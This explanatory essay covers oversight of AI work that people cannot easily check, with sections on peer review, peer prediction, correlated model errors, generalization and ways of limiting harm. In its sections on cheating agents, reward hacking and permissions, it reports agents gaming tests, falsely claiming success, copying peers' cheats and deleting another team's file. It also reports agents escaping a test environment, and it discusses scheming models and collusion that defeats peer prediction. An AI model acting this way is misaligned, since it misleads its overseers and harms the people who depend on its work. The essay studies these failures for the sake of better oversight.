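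Finally, people may dispute whether there is a fact at all. Moral realists think "eating animals is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone believes, and their opponents deny this. If the realists are right, the truth may still stay unknown; otherwise, the answer may depend on whose values count.

The remedies differ. An investigator can look for more evidence, and the person who wants a summary can say who will read it. The city can hold a vote, which gives the question "which option did most voters choose?" a correct answer, although the losing side may still think the majority chose badly. None of these remedies settles whether moral facts exist.

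*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the input resolves. The remaining uncertainty has a resolvable part, which more context could remove, and a subjective part, which nothing can remove. Suppose eight outputs are equally likely to be the desired one, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt narrows them to four, a clarifying question would narrow them to two, and the final choice is a matter of taste. The ceiling is then 1/3. Asking the question raises it to 2/3, and no model can do better. A lost fact fits neither part, because it has a definite value but nobody can supply it.

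### Credence goods

Buyers cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it, whereas they can judge the colour of a shirt before they buy it and the taste of a meal once they eat it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, using the removal of an appendix as an example. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so a good recovery does not show that the operation was necessary.

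The surgeon or mechanic who diagnoses a problem often also sells the treatment, and can profit from recommending one the customer doesn't need. Satisfied customers are little evidence of honesty, because a car runs just as well after a mechanic replaces a part that was never broken. Buyers can sometimes solve the problem by paying an independent expert, such as a pathologist who can tell whether a removed appendix was diseased.

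Professional advice from an AI is often a credence good. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that legal experts had validated. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. An answer's relevance to the question did not indicate that it was correct (rank correlation −0.46), so a client could easily be satisfied with bad advice.

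### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Legal experts could catch those mistakes, but on some tasks the experts are wrong too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, classify research tasks by how well people can judge the results:

- A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem is an example.
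- A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although they would struggle to write down the rule they use.
- A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Most physicists of the nineteenth century believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and a panel of them would have approved a paper that assumed it.

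A question of pure taste has no right answer, so people cannot be systematically wrong about it. The question can still be fuzzy, but systematic human error cannot make it hard to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI are mainly concerned with judging whether a new AI system is safe. One difficulty is combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 50 percent, a system that isn't scheming always gets a favourable paper, and a scheming one gets a favourable paper half the time. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make every result favourable even for a scheming system,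 the probability is about 9 percent, even when every result is reported correctly.

Human review will probably miss more errors in AI research than in human research, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

### Independent noise and shared error

Disagreement between judges is not fatal to oversight. Suppose that each judge's score equals the true value plus a bias b, which all the judges share, plus independent noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n judges is

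b² + σ²/n

With a shared bias of b = 1 and noise of σ = 2, one judge has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging four judges reduces it to 2 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but adding more judges can never bring it below 1. The spread of their scores can be used to estimate the noise but not the bias.

Voting has the same limitation. If five independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. On a misleading question that each judge gets right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of five judges is right 32 percent of the time and the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, so adding judges makes the wrong answer look more certain.

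### How consistent reviewers are

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

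| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26 percent) | 203 (23 percent) |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5 percent | 35 percent |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49 percent | 51 percent |

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers elsewhere are also inconsistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and finds that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

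When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the disagreements, 48 percent of the responses described the paper as a borderline case. Some committees differed over the value of the contribution, a question that may have no correct answer. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation came from personal opinion. If those opinions were independent, the average scores from two three-reviewer committees would correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced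 one another, which would make averaging less effective.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. The reviewers' scores for 414 accepted papers had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often other researchers had cited those papers seven years later. The scores of rejected papers did predict citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, but they were the closest thing to a ground truth available.

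### Peer prediction

If nobody can score raters against the truth, we can still score them against one another. The simplest method is to pay two raters whenever they agree. Suppose half of all essays are good, and each rater judges an essay correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Honest raters are both right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so they agree 68 percent of the time. Two raters who always answer "good" without reading the essays agree 100 percent of the time.

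In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a method that keeps raters from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A simple version takes how often raters' answers match on the same essay and subtracts how often they match on different essays. If honest raters match 68 percent of the time on the same essay and 50 percent on different essays, they score 18 points. Raters who always say "good" match 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they score 0.

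Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, rater A's score is

log P(B's answer given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

where an expert, who may know little about the subject, supplies the probabilities. In the essay example, the expert gives B a 50 percent chance of saying "good", and raises this to 68 percent when A says "good". With logarithms to base 2, A gains 0.44 when the two agree and loses 0.64 when they don't. If B is honest, A earns 0.10 on average by being honest, −0.10 by always saying "good" and −0.30 by always lying. Honesty is therefore A's best response.

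If both raters always say "good", an expert who knows this can predict B's answer without A's help, and A earns nothing. But an expert who still expects honest raters would give A 0.44 every time, more than four times what an honest rater earns on average.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

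log (actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and a second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty-five percent of people say yes and expect 80 percent to say yes. The other 35 percent know the capital is Canberra but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70 percent to say yes. The average prediction for "no" is about 23 percent, and the actual share is 35 percent, which gives "no" a score of +0.60 in base 2. "Yes" is less common than predicted and scores −0.23. The correct answer therefore gets the higher score, although it would lose a majority vote.

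Prelec's method is meant to elicit sincere answers, which can still be false. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the method's score to train models not to tell users what they want to hear. As the paper explains, the method assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that each person's opinion is an independent draw from the actual distribution. The method can work even for a question of taste, where the only fact to discover is what people think.

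Real people and models do not all start with the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy if the raters and experts are numerous and come from the same varied population. For a question with four possible answers and moderate differences in belief, their formula can require about 1,500 raters and as many experts to guarantee this. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, the same assumptions give about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

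### What these scores cannot detect

All these scores depend only on what people report, so two situations that produce the same reports get the same scores, even if the reports are true in one and false in the other.

For example, if both essay raters swap "good" and "bad", they match as often as before and still score 18 points. They can also outscore honest raters by using a shortcut. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and both raters call the long ones good. They match 100 percent of the time on the same essay and 50 percent on different essays, for a score of 50, and the method can't distinguish their shared shortcut from excellent judgment.

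The Bayesian truth serum cannot detect an honest mistake that everyone makes. If every physicist in a survey believes in the aether and expects all the others to believe in it, the method gives them all a score of zero, just as it would if the aether existed. Finding the mistake takes evidence from outside the group, such as an experiment or a few questions with known answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

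Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The questions had known answers, but the method did not use them. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that supplied the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

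Peer prediction also did well at telling honest from deceptive models when the expert was much weaker than they were. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the other answers because it cannot work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

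A stronger expert could make the scores worse. In one test, the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Using the larger model as an ordinary judge gave a correlation of 0.24, the highest in the comparison.

The method also depends on how many of the other participants are honest. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. In another experiment, a smaller expert was more resistant to deceptive majorities, though not reliably. The theorems only cover a single participant who considers lying while the rest are honest, so their guarantees don't extend to collusion.

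The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues think differences in prior beliefs may explain why the method is weaker outside science. That is discouraging for questions without a ground truth, because many of them are in fields where people start from different beliefs.

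### Agreement between models

A simpler approach is to measure how improbable an answer is under a second model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, in the answer. If an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 50 and 2 percent, the geometric mean is 10 percent and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. A high perplexity suggests an error.

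On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer had a higher perplexity under the second model than a right one in 73 percent of comparisons. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in 59 percent. The method needs no training and can catch confident errors, but only if the second model does not share them. Gorbett and Jana tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and there is evidence that shared mistakes become more common as models improve.

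*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

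Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three is equivalent to averaging 2.1 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because surprising events push everyone's errors in the same direction.

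Consensus can still help when the models' errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) picks the most common answer from several independently trained models, and finds that this can beat models trained to grade each step of a solution. It identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of model judges on false claims without giving them reference material. The judges jointly missed a false claim about 3 times as often as they would have with independent errors in one of its two main sets of claims, and about 18 times as often in the other.

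### Rubrics and model judges

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria. Manrique and colleagues found that such a judge ranked models on written answers about Colombian law in almost the same order as human experts, with a rank correlation above 0.88. But experts had already written a reference answer for each question, so the judge did not have to know the law itself. When a task is hard to supervise, the people who write the rubric may make the same mistakes as people judging the answers directly.

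In an experiment on scientific papers, AI judges agreed with each other much more when they had a reference answer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 papers and asked AI reviewers to find them. A panel of three models from different companies compared each review with the list of inserted errors, and the correlation between the models' verdicts was at least 0.90. When a similar panel judged whether criticisms of the unaltered papers were justified, with no list to consult, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58.

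The judges that used the list also did not favour reviews by models from their own company, and the list seems to be the reason. Kim and colleagues had each judge mark other models against its own answers, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that gets a question wrong accepts the same wrong answer from other models and marks the right answer wrong, so it also underrates models that know more than it does.

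AI reviewers can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *APRES* (2026) repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with committees of models and found that they could be much more consistent than human committees. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. It also found that, for 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews at a conference, the human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than the AI scores did, though neither set was independent of those decisions.

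Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 60 papers to get better AI reviews without changing the science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. This is stronger evidence against the reviewers than their disagreement with people, because we can tell that new wording hasn't improved a paper's results without knowing how good the paper is.

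## What can be used in place of verification

When nobody can check a piece of work, people can train an AI system on similar work that they can check. They can also ask for a simpler version of the work that comes with a way to check it, or limit how much damage a mistake can do.

### Training on checkable tasks

A developer might train a model on mathematics problems with known answers and then use it to judge research plans, hoping that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues name this approach, called generalization, as one of the two leading ways to train AI for hard-to-supervise tasks. The other is to give the AI better feedback on those tasks, for example through debate.

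Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six standard collections from the recorded answers of thousands of language models. In the formula they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

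1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is 50 percent if ability equals difficulty and 88 percent if ability is two units higher.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each collection into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. On a collection of 12,032 academic questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate. Human ratings of difficulty mostly had little relation to what the models got wrong, so people who pick "easy" training tasks by their own standards may misjudge the gap.

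These models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned by imitating example answers. Gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, seem to carry over better to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures this with an index, which is a model's relative gain on other tasks divided by its relative gain on mathematics. If mathematics scores rise by 20 percent and other scores fall by 5 percent, the index is −25 percent. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than models trained on example solutions, which often had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning.

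Even so, it is hard to predict whether training on one kind of task will help or harm a model's performance on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in which strategies a model uses. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. In their theory, training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and the model keeps its original preferences among those strategies.

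Suppose that on a new task the original model uses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. Only B and C work, so it succeeds half the time. If training favours A and B, the model drops C and uses B with probability 0.3/0.8, so its success rate falls to 37.5 percent. The model always succeeds if training favours only B and always fails if training favours only A. The mathematics scores could be equally good in all three cases.

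### From mathematics to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on checkable answers carries over to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies earned rewards from a verifier that checked only the final answer, and others from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response. The conversation score in the table is the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the tested model's response to a reference model's.

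| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone improved conversation about 45 percent as much as training on chat requests did. More checkable data did not close the gap. A similar model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3 for conversation.

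### Why nobody can measure success on the target

Yin and colleagues could measure how well training carried over to conversation because they had a score for it, although the score came from a model judge. A hard-to-supervise task has no reliable score, since human approval does not show that the work is correct. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to predict how well training will carry over to such a task.

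Suppose two models give identical answers on every checkable task, but on uncheckable tasks one answers correctly and the other gives wrong answers that convince reviewers. The second model will score as well as the first, or better, on every available measure. Researchers can study this problem using tasks with known answers, by withholding the answers during training and using them only to measure the result. But they then have to assume that their findings carry over to uncheckable tasks, and the results from Qwen and Gemma show that even two models with the same training data can behave differently.

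*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model without outside labels, which avoids relying on carry-over. The premise is that the model already has most of the relevant abilities before this training. The method matched or exceeded human supervision on crisp and fuzzy tasks, and also worked for training a general assistant. But such comparisons require a way to score the results, so they can't show that the method works where no score exists.

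### Code that passes its tests

Software projects have both automatic tests and people who decide what to accept, so they show how far passing a check can differ from doing the job. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has compared test results with those people's decisions.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

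| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100 percent | 25 percent |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91 percent | 100 percent |
| Poor documentation | 89 percent | 75 percent |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73 percent | 75 percent |
| Other problems of code quality | 64 percent | 50 percent |

Code that passed usually did its main job, but its documentation and formatting were about as likely to be poor as in code that failed. Only four attempts passed, which is too few for precise estimates. The passing code was still useful. METR estimated that a person could fix it in 26 minutes on average, while a typical task took the original developers 1.3 hours.

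METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Four maintainers, the people who approve changes to a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of those. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rate by this human baseline. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the AI's pass rate on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI's changes that passed.

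Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. METR warns that these results do not prove a lasting limit on ability, because the AI had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can also reject correct solutions that differ from it.

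### Agents that cheat

The code in METR's first study fell short even though the model could not see the tests. A system that knows how its work will be scored can also cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

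*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, so small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

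The wide range suggests that heavy cheating is avoidable, but a low rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Measured rates can also understate cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases.

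Cheating can carry over to new tasks, just as skills can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. These agents had only read about the cheat, so the experiment does not show what training on such cheats would do.

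### Rewarding only what is measurable

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding measurable work can make the whole job worse. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some. A bonus for measured results encourages the employee to work harder on those tasks. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, the unmeasured ones get less effort.

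Suppose a programmer is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them. Her employer asks for four hours of fixing bugs and four of writing documentation. Neither is of any use without the other, so the value of her work is the product of the hours spent on each, or 4 × 4 = 16. The employer then adds a bonus for every bug she fixes. She now works ten hours and spends them all on bugs, so the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. In a case like this, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

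If an employee's effort on a measured task makes an unmeasured one easier, a bonus for the first improves both. The same effect occurs in AI training. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the verifier rewarded only correct mathematics, yet the model's conversation score rose from 4.3 to 29.9. The comparison with an employee is loose, because a language model has no working day to divide between tasks. Still, training that rewards only passing tests does nothing to preserve good documentation where the two goals conflict.

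Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A software company could follow this advice by training one model intensively against tests and leaving the documentation to a person or another model.

### Asking for a checkable version

People can sometimes replace a task that can't be checked with a similar one that can. For example, a client who cannot afford to have a lawyer review a custom contract can ask for a contract made only of standard clauses that lawyers have already approved. A program can then compare the text with the approved clauses, although the client still has to decide whether standard terms suit her.

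The standard contract is usually worth less to the client. Suppose a sound tailored contract is worth $100,000 to her and the standard one $80,000, while a tailored contract with a serious flaw would cost her $500,000. If tailored contracts have such a flaw with probability p, their expected value in dollars is

100,000(1 − p) − 500,000p

This equals $80,000 when p is 1/30, so the standard contract is the better choice if more than one tailored contract in 30 has a serious flaw.

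The client could estimate this rate by paying lawyers to review a sample of tailored contracts. If the task is hard to supervise, the reviewers would miss many of the flaws, so the estimate would be too low and would make the uncheckable version look better than it is.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues gives a rough measure of what can be lost by rewarding only the part of a response that can be checked. On the same questions from many subjects, rewarding only the final answer led to a conversation score of 35.1, while rewarding the whole response led to 47.8. The mathematics scores differed by one point, so checking only the final answer was good enough for mathematics but missed much of what makes a response useful in conversation.

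### Limiting what an unchecked action can do

People can also limit the harm an action could do instead of checking it. In Ashby's formula, a regulator with few responses can still succeed if there are few disturbances. In the earlier pointer example, sixteen possible pushes and four possible pulls left at least four outcomes. If a barrier blocks every push of more than three notches, only four pushes remain, and the four pulls can always return the pointer to zero. A barrier around an AI system also blocks useful actions, which is part of Yampolskiy's objection to such limits.

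Narrow permissions are the simplest barrier. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and someone reviews its purchases once a month, it can waste at most $3,100 before a person notices. This holds however badly the agent chooses, and nobody has to judge individual purchases. But the limit also prevents the agent from accepting an offer that costs $5,000 up front and would save the company $2,000.

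Permissions help only if agents cannot bypass them. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

Agents may also need limits on what they can read. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, because most agents copied it anyway. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might work better, but agents could then no longer learn from honest attempts that failed.

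Reversible steps make mistakes less harmful but not less frequent. If the agent in Gray Swan's test had moved files to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, the other team could have recovered its file. But archived files still take up space, so the agent would have freed none until the 30 days ended. The other team would also have lost its file for good if it had not noticed by then that the file was missing.

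Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts by severity 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. About 79 percent caused no real damage or only a recoverable loss, 17 percent were hard to recover from, and 3.4 percent caused irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, a language model classified them, and people may be more likely to post about serious incidents, so they cannot show how often agents cause harm. They do suggest that most of the mistakes people notice are already easy to undo.

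Staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect. Suppose a company has a million users and a new feature would harm one in 1,000 of them. If the company releases the feature to 10,000 users first, it will harm about ten of them. If the company notices the harm and withdraws the feature, it spares about 990 others. But if the feature is safe and worth $1 a week to each user, a four-week trial costs the remaining 990,000 users almost $4 million in lost benefit.

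The trial also has to be large and long enough for the harm to appear. If no harm is seen among 10,000 users, the rule of three rules out only harm rates above about three in 10,000, so 300 people in a million could still be harmed. A small trial may miss harm that arises only at scale, such as when everyone follows the same investment advice and prices move against them.

Restricting an AI system's own actions does little when its output is advice. If a system recommends a merger, it is the directors who take the step that is hard to reverse. They could first buy a small stake in the other company and see how the two companies work together. If the merger was a good idea, waiting will lose them some of its benefits, and they may have to pay more for the remaining shares.

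## Whether the uncheckable tasks are the ones that matter most

Every substitute for verification gives something up, and for most work people can afford the loss. They may not be able to afford it if the tasks that nobody can check are also the ones where mistakes do the most harm. The objection from Ashby's law depends on that link, as its premises show:

1. An overseer can keep outcomes on target only by responding differently to the differences in an AI's behaviour that matter.
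2. When the AI is more capable than the overseer, the overseer can pick the right response only with a check that takes less skill or effort than the work.
3. Some tasks have no such check.
4. Those tasks include the ones where mistakes would do the most harm, and people cannot avoid them.

Problems outside PSPACE, random oracles and lost evidence are enough to establish the third premise. The objection depends on the fourth, because if it were false, people could give AI systems the work they can check and do without the rest.

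The fourth premise can be true even if dangerous tasks are usually easy to check. Suppose a company gives an AI 1,000 tasks, and the AI has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. On 999 of them, a mistake would cost $1 million, and reviewers would have a 0.1% chance of missing it. On the last task, a mistake would cost $1 billion, and reviewers would have a 50% chance of missing it. The expected loss from missed mistakes is about $100,000 for the 999 tasks and $50 million for the last one. Whether oversight works therefore depends on that one task, unless the company can leave it undone.

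### The checker as a noisy channel

Most checks are imperfect but useful, and information theory offers a way to measure them. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) related his law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. A correction channel carries extra information to someone who repairs a damaged message. In oversight, the check serves as this channel, and the overseer uses it to correct errors.

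*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) gives the law in this form:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(R; D)

H(D) and H(O) are the entropies of the disturbances and outcomes, and I(R; D) is the mutual information, the number of bits the regulator's response carries about the disturbance. Ashby's original formula, like the version in *Computational Mechanics*, subtracts all of the regulator's variety instead. The difference matters for an overseer who decides by tossing a coin, because the toss has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the AI's proposal.

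*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, proves a similar limit for control systems. In one step, observing the system lets a controller remove at most as much additional uncertainty as the mutual information between its controls and the system's state. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes this as a limit on all the uncertainty a controller can remove, but some can be removed without observing anything, as when an overseer rejects every proposal.

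Suppose the question is whether a proposal is safe, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A verdict that is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. The last column of the table shows how many such verdicts it takes for a majority to be right 99 percent of the time, if their errors are independent.

| How often a verdict is right | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed |
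|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.92 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 0.53 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 0.03 | About 130 |
| 50 percent | 0 | No number is enough |

A verdict that is right 40 percent of the time also carries 0.03 bits of information, because an overseer who knew its accuracy could reverse it. But the overseer of a hard-to-supervise task doesn't know how accurate the verdict is.

Repeating a check helps much less when the checkers share errors. If some flaw misleads all of them in 5 percent of cases, their majority verdict can be right at most 95 percent of the time, so it carries at most about 0.71 bits of information.

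But bits measure uncertainty rather than harm. If one proposal in 1,000 would be catastrophic and a checker is right 99 percent of the time, its verdict carries less than 0.01 bits, because there was little uncertainty to begin with. The checker still stops 99 percent of the catastrophic proposals, while rejecting 1 percent of the good ones. The objection therefore applies fully only where a verdict removes almost none of the uncertainty about the harm in question.

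### Why stakes and uncheckability might go together

Irreversibility is the clearest reason to expect a link between how hard a task is to check and how much it matters, because it makes mistakes more harmful and removes the feedback that would reveal them in time. Suppose a bad policy costs a city $1 million a week. If the city can drop the policy after four weeks, it loses $4 million and can try another. If it must keep the policy for ten years, it loses about $520 million and can't try another during that time.

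People spend more on checking when more is at stake, which is why a new drug goes through years of trials and a new biscuit recipe does not. A high-stakes task therefore remains uncheckable only when no amount of spending can produce the missing evidence.

### Plans that people cannot inspect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI alignment researcher, argues that people cannot tell by inspecting the most important plans whether their consequences will be good. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that a powerful AI searches through options people would not consider, and that the effects of its outputs depend on a real world nobody fully understands.

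Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks people cannot carry out such an act today, so an AI's plan for one would have to rely on knowledge they lack. They therefore could not work out everything the plan would do.

He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air comes out cold, but could build the machine and feel the air. Not understanding a design prevents someone from checking it only if trying it out is too dangerous, so the argument also has to show that safe trials are not enough.

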